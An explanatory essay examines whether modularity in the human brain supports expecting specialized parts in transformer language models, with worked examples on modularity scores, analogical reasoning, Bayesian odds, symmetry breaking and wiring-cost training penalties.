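# Brain modularity as evidence about transformers: the constraints that differ

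## The argument from brains to AI models, and how the two systems differ

Modularity is the extent to which a system divides into parts that work more or less separately. Neuroscientists have long applied the idea to the human brain, where damage to one area can take away a person's speech and leave most other abilities intact. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, also develop separate parts when they learn many skills at once. Some of them argue that large AI models will probably have specialized parts because brains do. This inference is open to doubt, because several of the pressures that may have produced specialized parts in the brain have no obvious equivalent in the transformer, the type of network that underlies nearly all current language models.

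The evidence for modularity in the brain is good, at least at a coarse scale. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes four networks of brain regions. The language network handles words and grammar, a theory-of-mind network supports reasoning about what other people think and feel, the multiple-demand network takes part in mathematics and logic, and an intuitive-physics network supports reasoning about objects and materials. Nearly every neurologically typical person has this same broad arrangement, whereas the side of the brain that handles language varies between people with no apparent disadvantage. Han and colleagues treat the constancy as a hint that the arrangement matters for intelligence. It could also arise because all humans inherit much the same developmental program. Researchers have long disputed how sharply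 the networks divide. Béna's doctoral thesis, *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2026), traces the dispute from an early school of strict localization through a holist reaction to present-day network neuroscience. Recordings from single cells complicate any clean map, since many neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning that one neuron responds to a combination of variables.

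### Ngo's argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the inference in October 2021 in "Emergent modularity and safety", a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place. In outline:

1. Brains have specialized parts. Neuroscientists have tied language, the storing of memories and emotional responses to particular regions.
2. Brains and large neural networks are alike in the respects that matter. Both are very large networks, and an optimization process shaped both: evolution and learning for the brain, training for the artificial network.
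3. So large AI models will probably have specialized parts as well.

Ngo originally presented the second step as a strong default, that people should expect to understand large networks in roughly the way they understand brains unless there are specific reasons to think otherwise. One reader objected that a network may well have more in common with a brain than with a support vector machine (an older and much simpler classification method) without our coming to understand it as we understand brains. Another remarked that the same sentence would be true of houses, because its truth depends entirely on the exceptions. Ngo compared his default to a base rate, a starting estimate that particular evidence then moves, but he also softened the opening of the post. He now claims only that knowledge of brains is often a good place to start when reasoning about networks. This weaker claim is hard to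 deny, but it settles little until someone examines the particular evidence.

Some arguments could strengthen the second step. One commenter thought modularity was common in large systems that arise by local optimization, meaning many small improvements. On that view, the brain is one example, and its biology is irrelevant. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modularity is critical to humans' efficient learning and strong generalization, so AI systems should need it too. Salatiello also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. The theorem supports building in assumptions that suit the problem, but it does not show that modularity is the right assumption.

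Ngo cared about modularity because, if a model's parts correspond to its abilities, developers might be able to find the part responsible for an unwanted ability and remove it. They could do this, for example, by setting the part's weights (the adjustable numbers that fix the strength of each connection) to zero. He called this module pruning. Removing a large part of a network would also damage abilities that developers want to keep, so he suggested training the model further afterwards, in the hope that the useful abilities would return without the unwanted one. In his example, a model trained on a huge scrape of the internet will learn to repeat the offensive text in it. Developers could zero out the neurons most responsible, then continue training on a smaller, cleaner dataset. He also suggested, as a highly speculative idea, that developers could train a model to misbehave in limited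 ways, so that the misbehavior would be concentrated in a part they could then remove.

The argument requires what Ngo called emergent modularity, which develops within a single network during training, as opposed to architectural modularity, which engineers create by joining several networks. His standard was looser than that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who required a module to be sealed off from information elsewhere in the system. Even so, the evidence he could cite from artificial networks was mixed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2021) had just announced a study by Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and others that sorted neurons into clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between. In many conditions, the trained networks clustered significantly better than random networks with the same distribution of weights. However, the study did not cover language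 models, and it measured connections, not abilities. Other researchers had found single artificial neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Zeroing out the part of a model that appears responsible for an ability may also leave some of that ability behind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that, even with strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that concept by altering a different part.

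Another commenter under Ngo's post raised the most important objection here. In a brain, neurons that lie close together communicate with fewer resources and less delay than neurons far apart. That alone could push neighboring neurons to form modules, since modules reduce the number of long connections the brain needs. Standard artificial networks lack this pressure, because every unit in one layer typically connects to every unit in the next, regardless of distance. If brains have modules because short connections use fewer resources, then the first step of Ngo's argument is true but gives little support to the third. Béna similarly divides the possible causes of modularity into physical forces acting "from below" and functional demands acting "from above". The inference from brains to transformers is easiest to justify if the causes are functional.

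### Three senses of "modular"

Ngo's notion of a module covers both how units are connected and what the connected units do. The brain literature adds where they sit. These properties often occur together in a brain, so it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. A toy network helps to separate them. It has eight units, numbered 1 to 8 in a row on a chip, and it has learned to add two numbers and to tell which of two numbers is larger.

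*Functional specialization* means that different units matter for different tasks. Switching off units 1 to 4 makes the network bad at adding but still good at comparing, and switching off units 5 to 8 does the reverse. In this kind of test, called ablation, researchers disable or replace chosen units and see which abilities suffer.

*Structural modularity* concerns connections only. The units fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between groups. LessWrong's *Modularity*, the forum's overview page on the subject, gives the usual criterion from graph theory, which is that more links fall inside the groups than chance would produce. A common measure is the quantity

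$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $m$ is the number of links in the whole network, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ counts the link-ends attached to that group's units. The fraction $L_c/m$ is the share of links that really do fall inside the group, and the squared term is the share one would expect if link-ends paired up at random. Suppose units 1 to 4 all link to one another, units 5 to 8 do the same, and a single link joins the two groups. That makes 13 links, six of them inside each group, and $Q = 2 \times (6/13 - 1/4) \approx 0.42$. If all eight units link to one another there are 28 links, and the same grouping gives $Q = 2 \times (6/28 - 1/4) \approx -0.07$, so the groups are no denser inside than chance would make them.

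*Topographic organization* means that units with similar functions lie near each other in physical space. The toy network has it if the adding units sit side by side, but not if adding and comparing units alternate along the row.

Any one of these can occur alone. For example, functional specialization occurs by itself if all eight units are linked to one another, but the odd-numbered units are silent during every comparison and the even-numbered units are silent during every addition. Removing a silent unit changes nothing, so each task depends only on its own four units. Yet the links form no groups, and unlike units sit next to each other. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a partial example in real networks. Networks trained on a set of related tasks with a penalty on large weights formed groups of neurons for the shared subtasks, but similar neurons were scattered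 at random across the network.

The 13-link version can be structurally modular without either group specializing if each group works out its own rough answer to every problem and the network averages the two. Switching off either group would then make both tasks somewhat worse. Moving the units around on the chip would not change $Q$. Something close to this happens in practice. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) describes networks made of two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The sub-networks specialized only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. Béna likewise found that moderate structural modularity was not sufficient, and that specialization appeared only when resources were tight and the environment itself was separable.

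Topographic organization can occur on its own in a smooth map. Suppose all eight units are linked again, and unit 1 responds most strongly to the smallest numbers, unit 8 to the largest, and the rest to sizes in between. Neighbors now have similar functions. But both tasks use the full range of numbers, so losing any one unit hurts both tasks, and the links still form no groups. Similarly, neighboring neurons in part of the visual cortex represent neighboring parts of the visual field, whatever the visual task.

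Modularity is harder to identify in real networks than in the toy example. Kording (2022) calls defining and measuring it an open problem, and part of the difficulty is deciding when two units count as similar. Researchers could compare how the units respond to changes in the input or how changes to the units affect the output. The effect on the output is the relevant measure for Ngo's purposes, because removing a part is useful only if doing so also removes the unwanted ability. His plan therefore depends on functional specialization, while the commenter's point that short connections use fewer resources applies most directly to structure and position.

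### What a transformer is

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and it lets a late layer use what an early layer added without any special connection between the two.

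Each layer has two main components. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. A head gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to the weights. In "the keys on the table are", a head might carry the plural from "keys" to the point where the model chooses between "is" and "are". *MLP neurons* work on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its input weights and sums them, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation $a$, and adds $a$ times its output vector back into the stream. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry.

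Engineers specify this layout and leave the contents to training. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network holds its knowledge in millions of weights. Current language models are far larger. The six that Han and colleagues examined have between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

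Training begins from random weights. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each point, predicts the next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. *Backpropagation* works backwards from the loss through every layer to calculate how much the loss $L$ would change if each weight $w$ changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This process repeats many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of text. In *shuffled training*, each batch mixes many kinds of text, so a physics forum, a novel and computer code may all contribute to a single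 step. Developers usually follow this with shorter stages that have other objectives, such as teaching the model to answer questions helpfully.

This recipe does not specify separate parts, and as Han and colleagues point out, the loss does not penalize the number of active neurons. They nonetheless report largely separate sets of neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Some newer designs do have a built-in division, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. The table compares the brain with the standard design, which has no such division.

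| Constraint | In the brain | In a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical space | Neurons occupy three-dimensional tissue, and a longer connection costs more volume, energy and delay | Neurons have no location that affects the computation, and no connection costs more than another because of its length |
| Energy | Neural activity is expensive; the brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, on the figure Han and colleagues cite | The loss contains no charge for activity |
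| Development | Genes guide the growth of regions and pathways, partly before experience begins | Layers share one repeated design and start from random weights |
| Learning rule | A synapse changes largely in response to signals available near it | Backpropagation gives each weight its own correction, calculated from one overall loss |
| Order of experience | One lifetime, in sequence, with long stretches spent on similar things | Batches mix all kinds of text throughout the main stage of training |

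## When a missing constraint weakens the argument

A difference between brains and transformers weakens Ngo's inference only if it concerns something that helps cause specialization in the brain. The table could list many more differences, such as brains being wet and computer chips dry, but most of them have no bearing on whether a transformer will develop specialized parts.

Philosophers arrived at this condition after simpler rules failed. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance between two things, unless we know it to be irrelevant, makes a further resemblance somewhat more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses an example from Peter Achinstein to show how counting resemblances can fail. "Has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color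 often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans gather.

In 1966, Mary Hesse set two requirements for an argument from analogy. In the system we know, the feature we want to infer must be causally connected to the features both systems share. We must also have no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the other system. Paul Bartha later loosened the first requirement to allow other connections, such as a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. He kept a version of the second, which he called the absence of a critical disanalogy. In Ngo's argument, the shared features are size and a history of optimization. Transformers have no penalty on long connections, which is a critical disanalogy if such a penalty produced the brain's specialized parts, but doesn't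 matter if size and optimization produced them.

Comparing brains does little to isolate the constraint that matters, because every brain faces all five at once. Correlation can support an analogy in other cases. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points.

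It also matters whether a constraint promotes or hinders specialization. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it was a better candidate then, because cold hinders life. Similarly, if one of the five constraints hinders specialization in brains, a transformer without it is more likely to have specialized parts.

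An analogy can fail even when it relies on a real causal link in the known system. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton gives the example of light. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists wrongly inferred that light waves did too. Norton doubts that any formal rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each must rest on facts about the particular case. For transformers, those facts have to come from experiments.

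### Four roles a constraint can play

A constraint can help cause specialization in different ways, and what its absence implies depends on which one applies. One example is the penalty on long connections, whose role can stay open for now.

The cost might be *necessary*, meaning that networks never specialize without it, whatever else they share with a brain. In that case, transformers should have no specialized parts, and the brain evidence would not support Ngo's argument.

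The pressure to keep connections short might be sufficient for specialization, so that any network under that pressure develops specialized parts, whatever it learns. In that case, the pressure would fully explain the brain's specialized parts. A transformer, which lacks this pressure, could still have specialized parts for some other reason, but the brain would give us no reason to believe in that other cause.

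A wiring cost might only strengthen specialization that the tasks already produce. Suppose that disabling four units of the toy network from the previous section cuts its accuracy at adding from 95% to 10% if it trained with a wiring cost, but only to 50% if it trained without one. We would then expect transformers, which have no wiring cost, to have specialized parts that are less sharply separated. Removing one to get rid of an unwanted ability would leave more of that ability intact and do more damage to others.

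The brain's penalty on long connections might affect only where the specialized parts lie. In that case, the same number of units would specialize in addition with or without the penalty, but with it they would sit side by side. Its absence in transformers would not hurt Ngo's plan, because software can set scattered weights to zero as easily as neighboring ones.

One constraint can affect different properties differently. Wiring cost could be necessary for topographic organization, strengthen structural modularity and have no effect on functional specialization. An experiment that measures only one of these properties therefore can't show how the constraint affects the others.

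### An example with numbers

Consider two hypotheses. On the first, task demands suffice, so any capable network that learns many different skills will develop specialized parts. On the second, biology is needed, and at least one of the brain's constraints is necessary. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of an observation $E$ on the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

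The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted the observation. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the task-demands hypothesis and its rival each give a probability of 0.9 that the human brain is modular. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so someone who began with even odds still has even odds after learning about the brain's language network. Now suppose researchers test a language model that lacks the constraints. The task-demands hypothesis gives a probability of 0.8 that they will find specialization, and its rival gives 0.2. If they find it, the ratio is 4, and the probability of the task-demands hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%. If they look properly and don't find it, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, and the probability falls to 20%.

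The brain evidence is still useful because there are other hypotheses. A third is that specialized parts are rare in any kind of network, which gives a probability of 0.1 of finding them in the brain and 0.1 in the language model. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the chance of finding specialization in the language model is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3, or about 37%. Learning that the brain is modular nearly eliminates the third hypothesis and raises that chance to about 48%. So brain modularity can make specialization in transformers more likely without helping us choose between the other two explanations.

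Even this modest gain is easy to count twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the facts behind an analogy are usually already part of our background knowledge, so they can't raise our confidence again. Wesley Salmon suggested that analogy mainly helps show that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. Ngo's comparison of his default to a base rate fits this view.

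The 0.2 is the most debatable figure. If a test finds "specialization" in almost any network, including an untrained one, both hypotheses predict a positive result and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. It would also be a mistake to multiply the ratio by itself for each new model, because six language models with similar designs and training data are not six independent observations. Treating them as independent would turn a ratio of 4 into 4,096.

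### Three symmetries

To go beyond made-up probabilities, we need an account of how particular constraints affect neurons, such as the one Whittington and Dorrell (2026) give in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They separate biological details that *constrain* which algorithms a brain can use from details that *serve* whatever algorithm it uses. In a computer, for example, a shortage of memory rules out some programs, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but does not determine which programs the chip runs. They argue that surprisingly few biological details constrain the algorithm, and that those few do so by breaking symmetries.

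A symmetry here is a change to the neurons that leaves the network's computation the same. The simplest is a change of scale. If a neuron fires twice as much and its outgoing connections become half as strong, the rest of the network receives the same signal. The brain's energy limits break this symmetry, because spikes and strong connections use a lot of energy and some scales use less than others. This makes the firing levels of single neurons informative. Researchers have explained tuning curves, which plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus, with the idea that brains represent things using as little energy as possible.

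Rotation matters more for specialization. Suppose two neurons carry two variables, $x$ and $y$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron could carry $x$ and the other $y$. Or the first could carry $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both pairs hold the same information, and later neurons can use either, but only the second pair shows mixed selectivity.

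But firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline rate high enough to keep it from falling below zero. That baseline is 1 for the specialized neurons and about 1.41 for the mixed ones, because $x$ and $y$ can be extreme together, which gives $x+y$ a wider range. If energy use is measured as the average squared firing rate, the specialized pair uses about 2.67 and the mixed pair about 4.67. Together, nonnegative rates and a penalty on energy use favor neurons that each carry one variable. Whittington and Dorrell think this helps explain the brain's functional cell types, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

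The result also depends on the data. If $x$ and $y$ are never extreme at the same time, so that their combinations fill a diamond with $|x|+|y| \le 1$ instead of a square, the mixed neurons need a baseline of only 0.71. The mixed pair then uses about 1.33 units of energy, against 2.33 for the specialized pair. Whittington and Dorrell say that modularity emerges only when the distribution of inputs is "square" enough, so an energy penalty and nonnegative rates are not enough to produce it. Whittington and Dorrell also use "modularity" for neurons that each carry one variable, which leads to functional specialization only if different tasks depend on different variables.

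The last symmetry is permutation, which the standard transformer also has. It breaks when something distinguishes one neuron from another. Wiring length does this because swapping two neurons can lengthen their connections, so neurons with similar tuning tend to cluster. Genetic cell types do it too. Most neurons, for example, either excite or inhibit the neurons they connect to, and can't switch. Breaking this symmetry lets researchers predict which neuron will have a given response and where it will be, but doesn't by itself determine whether neurons specialize. On this account, wiring length mostly determines where specialized parts lie, while the combination of energy constraints and nonnegative firing rates affects whether they exist. Nonnegativity isn't among the five constraints because engineers can give it to an artificial network through their choice of activation function.

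Whittington and Dorrell also work through a small task in which a penalty on the sum of squared weights determines which algorithm the network uses. The network receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and must report whether they match. A third input weakly signals the answer, with strength $\Delta$. One solution uses two neurons that read the third input. The other uses four neurons, each responding to only one of the four possible pairs of numbers. The sum of squared weights is $4/\Delta$ for the two-neuron solution and $8/\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ for the four-neuron solution. The sums are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. At $\Delta = 0.5$ they are 8 and 5.33, so the penalty favors the four specialized neurons, and at $\Delta = 1$ they are 4 and 4.62, so it favors the two-neuron solution.

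Jarvis and colleagues had already derived the same threshold in 2025 without a penalty on large weights. They compared how fast a network learns each solution, and the network ended up with the one it learned faster. Both a weight penalty and learning speed predict four specialized neurons at a small $\Delta$, so someone who finds them can't tell which was responsible. Because learning speed is enough, the penalty isn't necessary for specialization in this task.

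Whittington and Dorrell say that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". To test it, researchers must know what a brain area computes and work out its algorithm, and in vision they often don't know even the task. Most of the supporting work concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Whittington and Dorrell also say they are guessing that learning rules matter less than energy in most known cases. If they are right about energy and nonnegativity, though, there is less reason for Ngo's optimism about understanding networks. Those two constraints make single neurons easier to interpret, so brains may be easier to understand than networks without them.

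### The reply about locality

A participant in a 2022 LessWrong thread made an intuitive case for discounting the brain evidence, arguing that organs are compact for logistical reasons. Digestive cells sit together so that food can reach them, and information-processing cells sit together because communication is slow. If bodies could teleport oxygen, sugar and signals, heart cells and digestive cells might be scattered everywhere, with many more connections between them. Artificial networks have something like teleportation because they have no penalty for long connections.

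Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed that "physics is local" is one reason for modularity. But if it were the only reason, he replied, computer-based designs without locality would never be modular, and some are. A single clear case is enough to show that locality isn't necessary, but it doesn't show how often such designs are modular or how much of the brain's modularity comes from locality. Bushnaq was thinking of the clustering scores from the Berkeley study of trained networks, and noted that nobody in his group had scored the brain on the same scale. Those scores measure only connections, and the other participant objected that specialization might need a different explanation from modularity.

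Bushnaq found it hard to imagine that a limit on connections wouldn't promote modularity, because a network would have to keep the most necessary links, and some features of the world are more closely linked than others. But he conceded that many early artificial networks "mash everything together" and outperform designs with a part for each subtask. He considered size as a possible explanation. The more parameters a network has, the more they interact, and training may succeed only by setting many of those interactions to zero. Tiny networks would then be non-modular, while brains and very large models would both be modular. That would favor Ngo, since transformers can be large, as brains are, but Bushnaq's group had yet to test this conjecture.

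### Two tests

Researchers can test a constraint's effect by adding it to an artificial network and comparing the result with an otherwise identical network that lacks it. If specialization appears only in the constrained network, the constraint can produce it under those conditions. If both networks specialize but the constrained one does so more sharply, the constraint strengthens specialization. If only the positions of the units change, the constraint affects placement but not specialization. Most of these experiments use small networks because training them repeatedly takes little compute, so an effect may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters.

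The other test looks for specialization in networks that lack the constraint. Finding it shows that specialization doesn't require the constraint, whatever the constraint's role in the brain, provided the network really lacks it. Ordinary training may impose a milder version. A penalty on large weights, for example, resembles a mild limit on energy use. Failing to find specialization is harder to interpret, because a transformer differs from a brain in many ways, and any of them could be responsible.

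## Physical space and the cost of wiring

An axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's signals to other cells, takes up space along its whole length. The cell uses energy to build it, maintain it and recharge it after each spike. Signals also take time to travel along it, and shortening that time requires a thicker axon. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so an axon that carries signals twice as far in the same time must be about twice as thick, which gives it about four times the cross-section and eight times the volume.

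A brain can save on all three by placing neurons that communicate often close together. Neuroscientists call this wiring economy. Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues developed the theory between 2002 and 2006 in papers on cortical circuits, maps in the brain, and the relation between the structure and function of neurons. Its simplest form assumes that the connections are fixed and that neurons are arranged to keep them as short as possible. This can explain why neurons with related functions are neighbors, but not why they have those functions, because only their positions vary. For wiring economy to affect what neurons do, it must also influence which connections exist.

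Biological neural networks have a higher wiring cost than they would if rearranged to minimize it, but a much lower one than the maximum, according to a 2006 result by Kaiser and Hilgetag cited in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025). Most connections are short, and a small number of long ones are important. Delay can also be useful. The barn owl locates sounds with the help of precisely tuned delays, which result from the spatial layout of its circuits.

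Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing brains with computer chips. Chip engineers have long known a regularity called Rent's rule. If a block of a circuit contains $N$ elements, the number of connections $E$ that cross its boundary follows

$$E = kN^p$$

where $k$ and $p$ are constants for the circuit. Take a cube of 1,000 elements, ten along each edge, in which every element connects only to its nearest neighbors. Connections then leave the cube only through its surface, which grows as the two-thirds power of the volume. So $p$ is 2/3 and about $100k$ connections cross the boundary. With $p = 0.75$ the number is about $178k$. With $p = 1$ it is $1{,}000k$, which is what happens when elements connect without regard to position. An exponent above 2/3 means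 that a three-dimensional network has more long connections than it would if elements connected only to their neighbors.

Bassett's group found that human brain networks, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and computer chips all obey Rent's rule and have some hierarchical modularity, meaning modules that contain smaller modules. In each case, the pattern of connections had a higher dimension than the physical space holding it, and the wiring was economical but not minimal. The Rent exponent estimated for the human brain also accounted for how the volume of white matter, which contains the long axons, grows with the volume of gray matter across a wide range of mammals. Bassett and colleagues suggest that brains and chips both trade off economical wiring against complex connections. The comparison with chips doesn't show that the need to save wiring creates the modules, though, since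 engineers also divide a chip into blocks to design and test each one separately.

### A penalty on distance

Researchers can give an artificial network a wiring cost by assigning each unit a position and adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \, d_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much wiring matters relative to the task. Setting every distance to 1 gives the ordinary L1 penalty, which penalizes a connection's strength regardless of its length. L1 is therefore the natural baseline for measuring the effect of distance.

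Suppose four units sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a row. Two handle task A and two handle task B, and a connection of strength 1 joins each pair. In the order A, B, A, B, each connection has length 2 and the sum is 4. In the order A, A, B, B, each connection has length 1 and the sum is 2. The network computes the same thing in both arrangements, so the task loss is identical, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ the total loss is 0.02 lower for the grouped one. In this example the penalty only moves parts that already existed, since disabling the two A units ruins task A and leaves task B intact in either arrangement.

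The penalty can do more if the tasks also share connections. Add two weak ones to the grouped arrangement, each of strength 0.1. One joins the units at positions 2 and 3, so its length is 1. The other joins the units at positions 1 and 4, so its length is 3. Suppose each lowers the task loss by 0.002, because the A units give the B units a little help and vice versa. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the short connection adds $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.001$ to the loss, less than it saves. The long one adds 0.003, more than it saves, so the network does better overall without it. The outcome changes with $\lambda$:

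| $\lambda$ | Cost of the short connection | Cost of the long connection | Cross-task connections that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | both |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | the short one |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.009 | neither |

Under a plain L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$, each would cost 0.001 and both would survive.

Removing these cross-task connections raises the modularity score $Q$, with each link weighted by its strength, from 0.41 with both connections to 0.45 with one and 0.50 with none. Once both are gone, disabling the A units has no effect on task B. The network is more specialized but slightly worse at its tasks, because the connections had helped it perform them. So a wiring cost can increase specialization if it is strong enough relative to what the tasks gain by sharing.

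Gradient descent alone may never find the grouped arrangement, because it changes weights but doesn't move units. To turn A, B, A, B into A, A, B, B, the unit at position 2 would have to unlearn task B and learn task A, and the network would do worse in the meantime. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) therefore combined the distance penalty with a step that swaps units, and named the method brain-inspired modular training. At regular intervals, it ranks the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections, then swaps each high-ranking unit with whichever unit in the same layer reduces the wiring most. Because of permutation symmetry, a swap leaves the network's output unchanged.

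### Small networks with a wiring cost

In one test, Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network with four inputs and two outputs. The first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4, and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. The network separated into two parallel parts, one for each output. On a regression problem where their method produced two parallel modules, an L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network with no clear modules and a higher test loss.

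Performance usually fell only slightly. On the problem with two outputs, the prediction error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074, and accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On one mathematical formula the error rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, though it was still low. The researchers also applied the method to a tiny transformer with two layers and a 32-number residual stream, which had to infer the slope of a line from one example. Its error rose from 0.000072 to 0.00018.

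Modular addition is a single task, so it doesn't divide as obviously as a problem with two independent outputs. The network must add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Training with the wiring cost still produced three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the arrangement to a majority vote, in which the modules work on the same problem and jointly correct errors. Structural modularity can therefore arise without a division of labor between tasks, so groups of densely connected neurons in a brain are weak evidence that different tasks created them.

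Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, placed recurrent networks in three-dimensional space. Units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so the network can hold information over time. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) built on the same networks and describe the set-up in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*. The 100 units occupy evenly spaced points in a 5 by 5 by 4 box. In each trial, the network sees a goal in one of four locations for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10 steps. It then sees two options for 20 steps and must choose the one closer to the goal. The networks that Sheeran, Ham and colleagues analyzed were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

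The penalty in these networks multiplies each connection's strength by its length and by an extra factor, communicability, which combines all the routes between two units, including indirect ones. Training under this penalty produced modular networks with a small-world structure, in which most connections are local but a signal can get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Units with similar functions were located near each other.

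Achterberg and colleagues report that single units still had mixed selectivity, and that the networks solved the task with a code that used little energy. So a wiring cost can produce modules and an orderly layout without making each unit respond to a single variable. That fits Whittington and Dorrell's account, in which wiring length mainly determines where neurons with a given tuning lie. The result is limited as evidence about functional specialization, because each network learned only one kind of decision and so had no other tasks for different modules to handle.

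Sheeran and colleagues compared the combined penalty with plain L1, and tested length and communicability separately. For each penalty, they trained 1,000 networks of the kind described above at gradually increasing penalty strengths. They trained another 100 networks that communicate through discrete spikes, as neurons do. The spiking networks classified recordings of spoken digits in English and German, with 20 possible answers, and reached more than 45% accuracy, where chance is 5%.

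In both kinds of network, modularity increased during training under both the combined penalty and plain L1, but it increased more under the combined penalty. A network can therefore become modular without any information about where its units are. The two penalties differed more clearly in the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly a network spreads its connection strength. If four connections share the total equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 70% of the total and the others 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits. Among spatially embedded networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that a network can be modular in many ways, and that spatial constraints restrict it to a small set of them.

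The effect of distance also weakened over training. Halfway through, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the total strength was −0.43, so longer connections were weaker. By the end it was −0.28. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, a study of recurrent networks with the geometry of a real brain, reports a similar pattern. The networks first developed a structure that followed the geometry, then lost part of it as they learned the task. Only networks with a spatial embedding predicted brain activity in held-out scans, and this depended on placing the regions in their true arrangement.

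Network size also affects the result. In *Paying the price for reach* (2025), recurrent networks learned a seasonal foraging task under a similar penalty. As the penalty increased, the networks became more modular and their connections shorter, though they kept a few crucial long ones. All of them reached high accuracy. But networks of 100 units or more responded differently to strong penalties than networks of 50, and the best range for the penalty depended on size. These networks differ far less in size from each other than from a language model.

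Testing for functional specialization requires several tasks. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 400 recurrent units, arranged on a 20-by-20 grid, on 20 tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks draw on a shared pool of subtasks, so an efficient network can reuse one group of units for several tasks. The researchers trained some networks with the distance penalty and swapping, some with L1 alone, and others with no penalty. The researchers then grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task.

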